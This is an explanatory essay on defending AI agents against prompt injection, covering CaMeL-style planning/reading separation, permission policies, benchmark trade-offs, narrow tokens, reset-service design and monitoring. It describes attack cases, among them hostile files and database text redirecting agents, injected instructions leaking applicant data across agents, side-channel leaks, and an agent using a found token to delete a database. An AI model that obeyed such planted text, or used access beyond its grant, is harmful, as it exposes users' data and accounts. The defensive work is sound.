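Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails and then change a supplier's bank details. After the assistant reads an outsider's email, it can still show the employee a summary but can no longer edit supplier records. The employee has to request the change in a new conversation. If the input contains text from two customers, the assistant should keep only the permissions that both have, because each can see records that the other can't.

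The fourth step is necessary because anything in a model's input can affect everything it writes afterwards. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents that enforces such labels. A program can copy the conversation, read risky text in the copy and then discard the copy. The main conversation stays clean, but any value returned from the copy keeps its low label.

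Uploaded files are easy to mislabel, since an employee may upload an invoice that a supplier wrote. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) suggest a separate label for such files, so that their contents can't flow into a payment or an outgoing email without special permission.

### Separating planning from reading

Lowering privileges can stop an agent halfway through a legitimate job. Another approach is to have the model choose its actions before it reads any outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, most of which use some form of this separation:

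| Design | How it limits the model | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make the model pick the wrong action, if the user wrote the text |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the wording of an email |
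| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program before outside text arrives | Change the values that the program passes along |
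| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the steps before the removal |

In one example of the map-reduce design, an agent looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model read every file, a hostile file could make it send other documents to an attacker. If a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice, a hostile file can at most cause itself to be sent to accounts.

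For an analytics assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model write the query and the analysis code without ever seeing the data. This prevents hostile text in a database record from reaching the model, but it also means the model can't check whether the result answers the question.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, combines the dual LLM and code designs with permission checks on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

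1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the channel. It writes a short program that reads the channel, asks a second model for Bob's address and sends the message there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. The second model, which has no tools, picks out an address. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
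4. Before sending the message, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool, which can refuse an address from an untrusted source.

If an attacker posts an instruction to forward the whole channel, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. If the attacker posts a false address for Bob, the program will use it unless the policy in step 4 blocks it. A strict policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, so the assistant could not do the job.

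### What the guarantee covers

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that such text can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. CaMeL's policies then restrict what data each step may use.

The guarantee leaves out several things that matter to companies:

- CaMeL trusts the user's request. It therefore gives much less protection to a public support chat, where the user may be the attacker.
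- It does not check whether text is true. A hostile calendar entry can still change the schedule that an assistant sends to someone's boss.
- Information can leak through indirect signals. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that contacts a website a secret number of times, which lets the website's owner learn the secret by counting.

Garby and colleagues found further leaks of this kind in CaMeL's interpreter. One arises because CaMeL labels a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If a program leaves the variable unchanged because an account balance is high, the unchanged value reveals that the balance is high without carrying the label. Their own system has computer-checked proofs that rule out this type of flaw.

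Connecting several protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents that all used CaMeL, and asked the coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a coworker on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. An instruction hidden in the database was still in the summary. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

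One defense sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On the benchmark its developers used, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with the separate channels. Signing messages is a simpler measure, and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that it cut successful injections between agents from 31% to 2.8%. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has already been compromised can still sign a malicious one.

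### How many tasks CaMeL completes

AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Tallam and Miller cite a figure of 67% for the tasks CaMeL completes on this benchmark. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. CaMeL still separates planning from reading when the policies are off. Garby and colleagues also tested their own agent, Randori. The attack counts cover only the runs that finished.

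| System | Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

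Turning the policies on cut CaMeL's completion rate from about 70% to 37.5% and stopped the few attacks that had been getting through. On these figures, the separation alone stops most attacks, and the policies add little protection for the number of tasks they prevent. But in two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call. An attacker who knew which tasks a company automates would choose attacks that use the same tools as those tasks, and the policies matter more against such attacks.

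*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off across all of AgentDojo. An adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the system the paper proposes, completed 59 tasks but stopped fewer attacks.

### Successors in 2026

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies because its planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data in advance. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan can allow the file to supply the payment details. The model gives this approval before it reads the file, so the file's text can't influence the approval. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited such an approval by replacing the contents of a file that the user had told the agent to follow.

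*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou and colleagues) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT's software traces every path through the program beforehand, finds one that lacks the approval and sends it back to the planning model for repair. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

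*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a screen. It reports that a CaMeL-based agent had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. The overhead was 29.6 times for an agent based on a rival system, because that system calls the planning model again at every step. Manipulated images still got past the strongest extra check tested.

All of these results come from benchmarks, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems would work with a company's real documents and staff. The evidence from production is about simpler designs. Most of the deployed agents that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied follow workflows that people laid out in advance, which resembles planning before reading, and some have read-only access.

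### Checks between a proposal and its execution

A company can put a deterministic check (a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same input) between the model's tool call and the software that carries it out. The check should take its facts from the company's own systems. For example, a refund function should look up the order's price in those systems rather than rely on the model for it.

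The check also has to run for every request. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies describes a support agent that looks up accounts. The company grants the agent broad access at startup and then reuses that decision. When an attacker takes over a scheduling component, the agent can still call account functions that should have needed fresh permission, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

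A system should check a request and act on it in a single operation. If two requests for a £50 refund arrive together, both may pass the check for earlier refunds before either is paid. The refund service can prevent this by locking the order while it checks and pays.

### Narrow credentials and reversible actions

An access token often works for anyone who holds it, including an agent that finds one. In *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo recommend giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and issuing tokens with tight limits.

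For a refund agent, this could work as follows:

1. The agent's software asks a token service for permission to refund order 4417.
2. The token service checks that the agent is handling that customer's case.
3. It issues a token that allows one refund on that order and expires in five minutes.
4. The payment service accepts the token only from the program that requested it, then marks it as used.

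If the token later turns up in a log, it is useless. The token that the PocketOS agent found was neither short-lived nor limited to a narrow purpose. Short-lived tokens do not help if the token service issues one for any request, so the second step has to rely on the company's case records rather than the agent's explanation.

Making actions reversible limits the damage when a harmful one passes every check. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, and a payment system can hold large transfers until the next morning. Backups need separate credentials, or the agent that deletes the data may delete them too. A company cannot take back a sent email or a disclosed medical record, so sending and disclosing need stricter checks beforehand.

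### A password reset in full

Suppose a customer who can't log in tells a support assistant that they have forgotten their password. The assistant may propose a reset but can't carry one out. Its request contains only an action and an account name:

```json
{"action": "propose_password_reset", "account": "maria.k"}
```

The request has no field for an email address, since the company already has one on file. The reset service, which is ordinary code, then does the following:

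1. It rejects any request with extra fields and any session that has already made three requests.
2. It looks up the account. If the account belongs to an administrator, or its email address changed in the past week, it passes the case to a person.
3. It stops if the account has already had three reset emails that day.
4. It creates a link that works once and expires in 15 minutes, and sends it to the address on file.
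5. It shows the same message in the chat whatever happened: "If this account exists and is eligible, we will contact its registered address."

The fixed message prevents a stranger from using the assistant to find out who has an account. The model never receives the reset link and so can't reveal it. The old password keeps working until someone uses the link, and the customer still needs their second factor to log in.

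The system logs the conversation, any help pages it retrieved, the model version and the exact request. It also records the session, the service's decision, the rule behind that decision, and when someone used the link. It leaves out the link itself, because anyone who can read the log could use the link to take over the account.

An attacker who completely fools the model can make it propose a reset for another person's account, but the link goes to the owner. If the model adds the attacker's email address to the request, the first step rejects it. This would have stopped the method used against Instagram accounts.

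An attacker who manipulates the model can still cause some harm, such as making it send the account owner three unwanted emails a day. These emails use up the owner's daily allowance, so the owner needs another way to get help. If hostile text has got into a help page, the model's reply may direct a genuine customer to enter their password on a fake website. Removing outside links from replies makes this attack harder. A reply may also state that a link has been sent when it hasn't, so the chat window should display the service's message separately from the model's text.

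An attacker who controls the owner's mailbox will receive the link, as they would from an ordinary web form. The design also does not help customers who have lost access to their mailbox. If a customer is already logged in, the company can use the narrower design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, in which the assistant only directs the customer to the settings page.

### What to monitor

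A log of the chat alone would show what a customer typed but not any retrieved document that misled the model. David C suggests recording enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its tool use and its API calls. The six agencies also recommend logging changes to an agent's identity and privileges, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

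Failed calls are especially useful because an attacker usually has to experiment. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker will fail about 199 times on average before succeeding. Suppose every failure produces a rejected call and the software blocks the attacker after ten. The attacker then has only about a 5% chance of succeeding first:

$$1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 0.049$$

Many failed attacks leave no rejected call, because the model ignores the hostile text and proposes no call. An attacker can open new sessions, so the software should count failures by account, network address and type of request as well as by session. Fifty malformed requests spread over a month are probably the model's own mistakes, but 20 attempts in an hour to add an email address to a password reset deserve immediate attention.

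A company also has to monitor successful calls, because an alert based on failures would probably have missed the Instagram takeovers. A sudden rise in resets, or many resets from one location, could have revealed them sooner.

Full logs are expensive to store and contain the same customer data the company is trying to protect. They need their own access limits and a deletion date. Someone also has to respond to the alerts, or the software has to reduce the agent's permissions automatically, as the six agencies suggest.

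### Official guidance and Nadella's proposal

In guidance published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They advise expanding an agent's access gradually and letting system designers, not the agent, decide when a person must approve an action. Until standards mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

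The limit to non-sensitive tasks, taken literally, would rule out most support assistants that look up customer records, so many companies will ignore it. The guidance would be more useful to them if it ranked its recommendations. It lists filters, trust scores for agents and second agents as reviewers alongside narrow permissions, even though the first three can all be fooled, while an agent can't use a permission it doesn't have.

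On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat AI models as insider risks, meaning employees and others who could cause harm through their legitimate access. His reason, quoted in Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, is that any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". This applies even to models that are not malicious.

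Nadella wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, according to NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI*. He also wants them to keep tamper-proof records and ensure that an authorised person can always stop a model mid-task. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports that these controls would operate outside the model, which might recommend a transaction but could not execute it.

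The comparison with insiders is helpful because companies already limit what one employee can do alone. It is less accurate about deterrence, since a model has no job to lose, and about scale, since one weakness may affect thousands of copies at once. The emergency brake should cancel the agent's credentials, because telling the agent to stop works only if it obeys. Even then, a person may be too slow to use the brake, as the PocketOS database disappeared in nine seconds. Microsoft may profit if companies adopt this approach, because it sells them AI models and infrastructure, but the argument for outside controls does not depend on who makes it.

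### Usefulness and engineering cost

The most serious objection is that a secure agent may be too limited to be worth having. CaMeL's results with policies support this objection, though 16 banking tasks are a small sample. Some of the tasks it could no longer complete were unsafe to begin with. An agent that follows any payment instructions in a file is vulnerable to anyone who can change the file, so refusing that task is reasonable.

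Tallam and Miller propose matching an agent's restrictions to the risk of each action. An agent could read public information after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a user's files, and face full checks before sending money. This would preserve more of the agent's usefulness, but the confirmation step relies on people, who may approve requests without reading them.

The designs also take time to build and run. Tallam and Miller estimate that using a second model to read ten emails could add more than ten seconds, based on the speed of GPT-4, now an old model. A company with hundreds of tools would also need to write and maintain a policy for each. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and offer no production results for their own proposals. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, suggests making AI teams responsible for the model and platform teams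 responsible for the ordinary software around it.

Most companies can begin by adding checks on a few dangerous actions and narrowing credentials, both of which use familiar engineering. A system like CaMeL makes most sense when an agent has to read untrusted text and use powerful tools in the same task.

### Errors of content

Permissions don't prevent invented policies or wrong revenue figures, and they can't detect when a permitted action is based on a false statement. Garby and colleagues note that four separate research systems still had much the same failures, such as payments based on a file whose contents an attacker had replaced. They regard this as a limit of controlling where data flows rather than a defect in any one system.

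Quoting the exact policy or using approved definitions for business figures can also reduce these errors. For the payment, the company can compare the file with a purchase order that the file's author can't edit. If no independent record exists, code can't verify the claim, and someone has to investigate before the company pays.

### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Models have become much harder to fool, and *INFUSE* (2026) suggests that improving the model can matter more than adding outside controls. The study tested adapted versions of CaMeL and another permission system, Progent, on agents that use a command line. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks, but training the model to resist injection did. The study limits this conclusion to its own adaptations. Permissions may also be unusually hard to apply to a command line, because one tool can read, send or delete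 almost anything.

Florian Tramèr, who helped create CaMeL, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have improved at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". Schmidt Sciences funds his work, and he made the remark before the latest models came out. Attacks on those models now succeed rarely enough that a company could reasonably rely on the model alone where an error would do little harm.

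Serious actions can depend on facts that only the company's systems hold, such as which email address belongs to an account, and a better model would still lack those facts. A more capable agent may also be better at finding a forgotten password or a gap in its restrictions, so it matters more what its credentials allow it to do.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested their multi-agent defence on five models and found that it reduced task completion less as the models became more capable, and only modestly for the strongest. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella Warns AI Is Becoming An 'Insider Risk'* quotes Nadella's view that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". A company that builds this way can adopt a stronger model to get better work while keeping the same limits on what the model may do.
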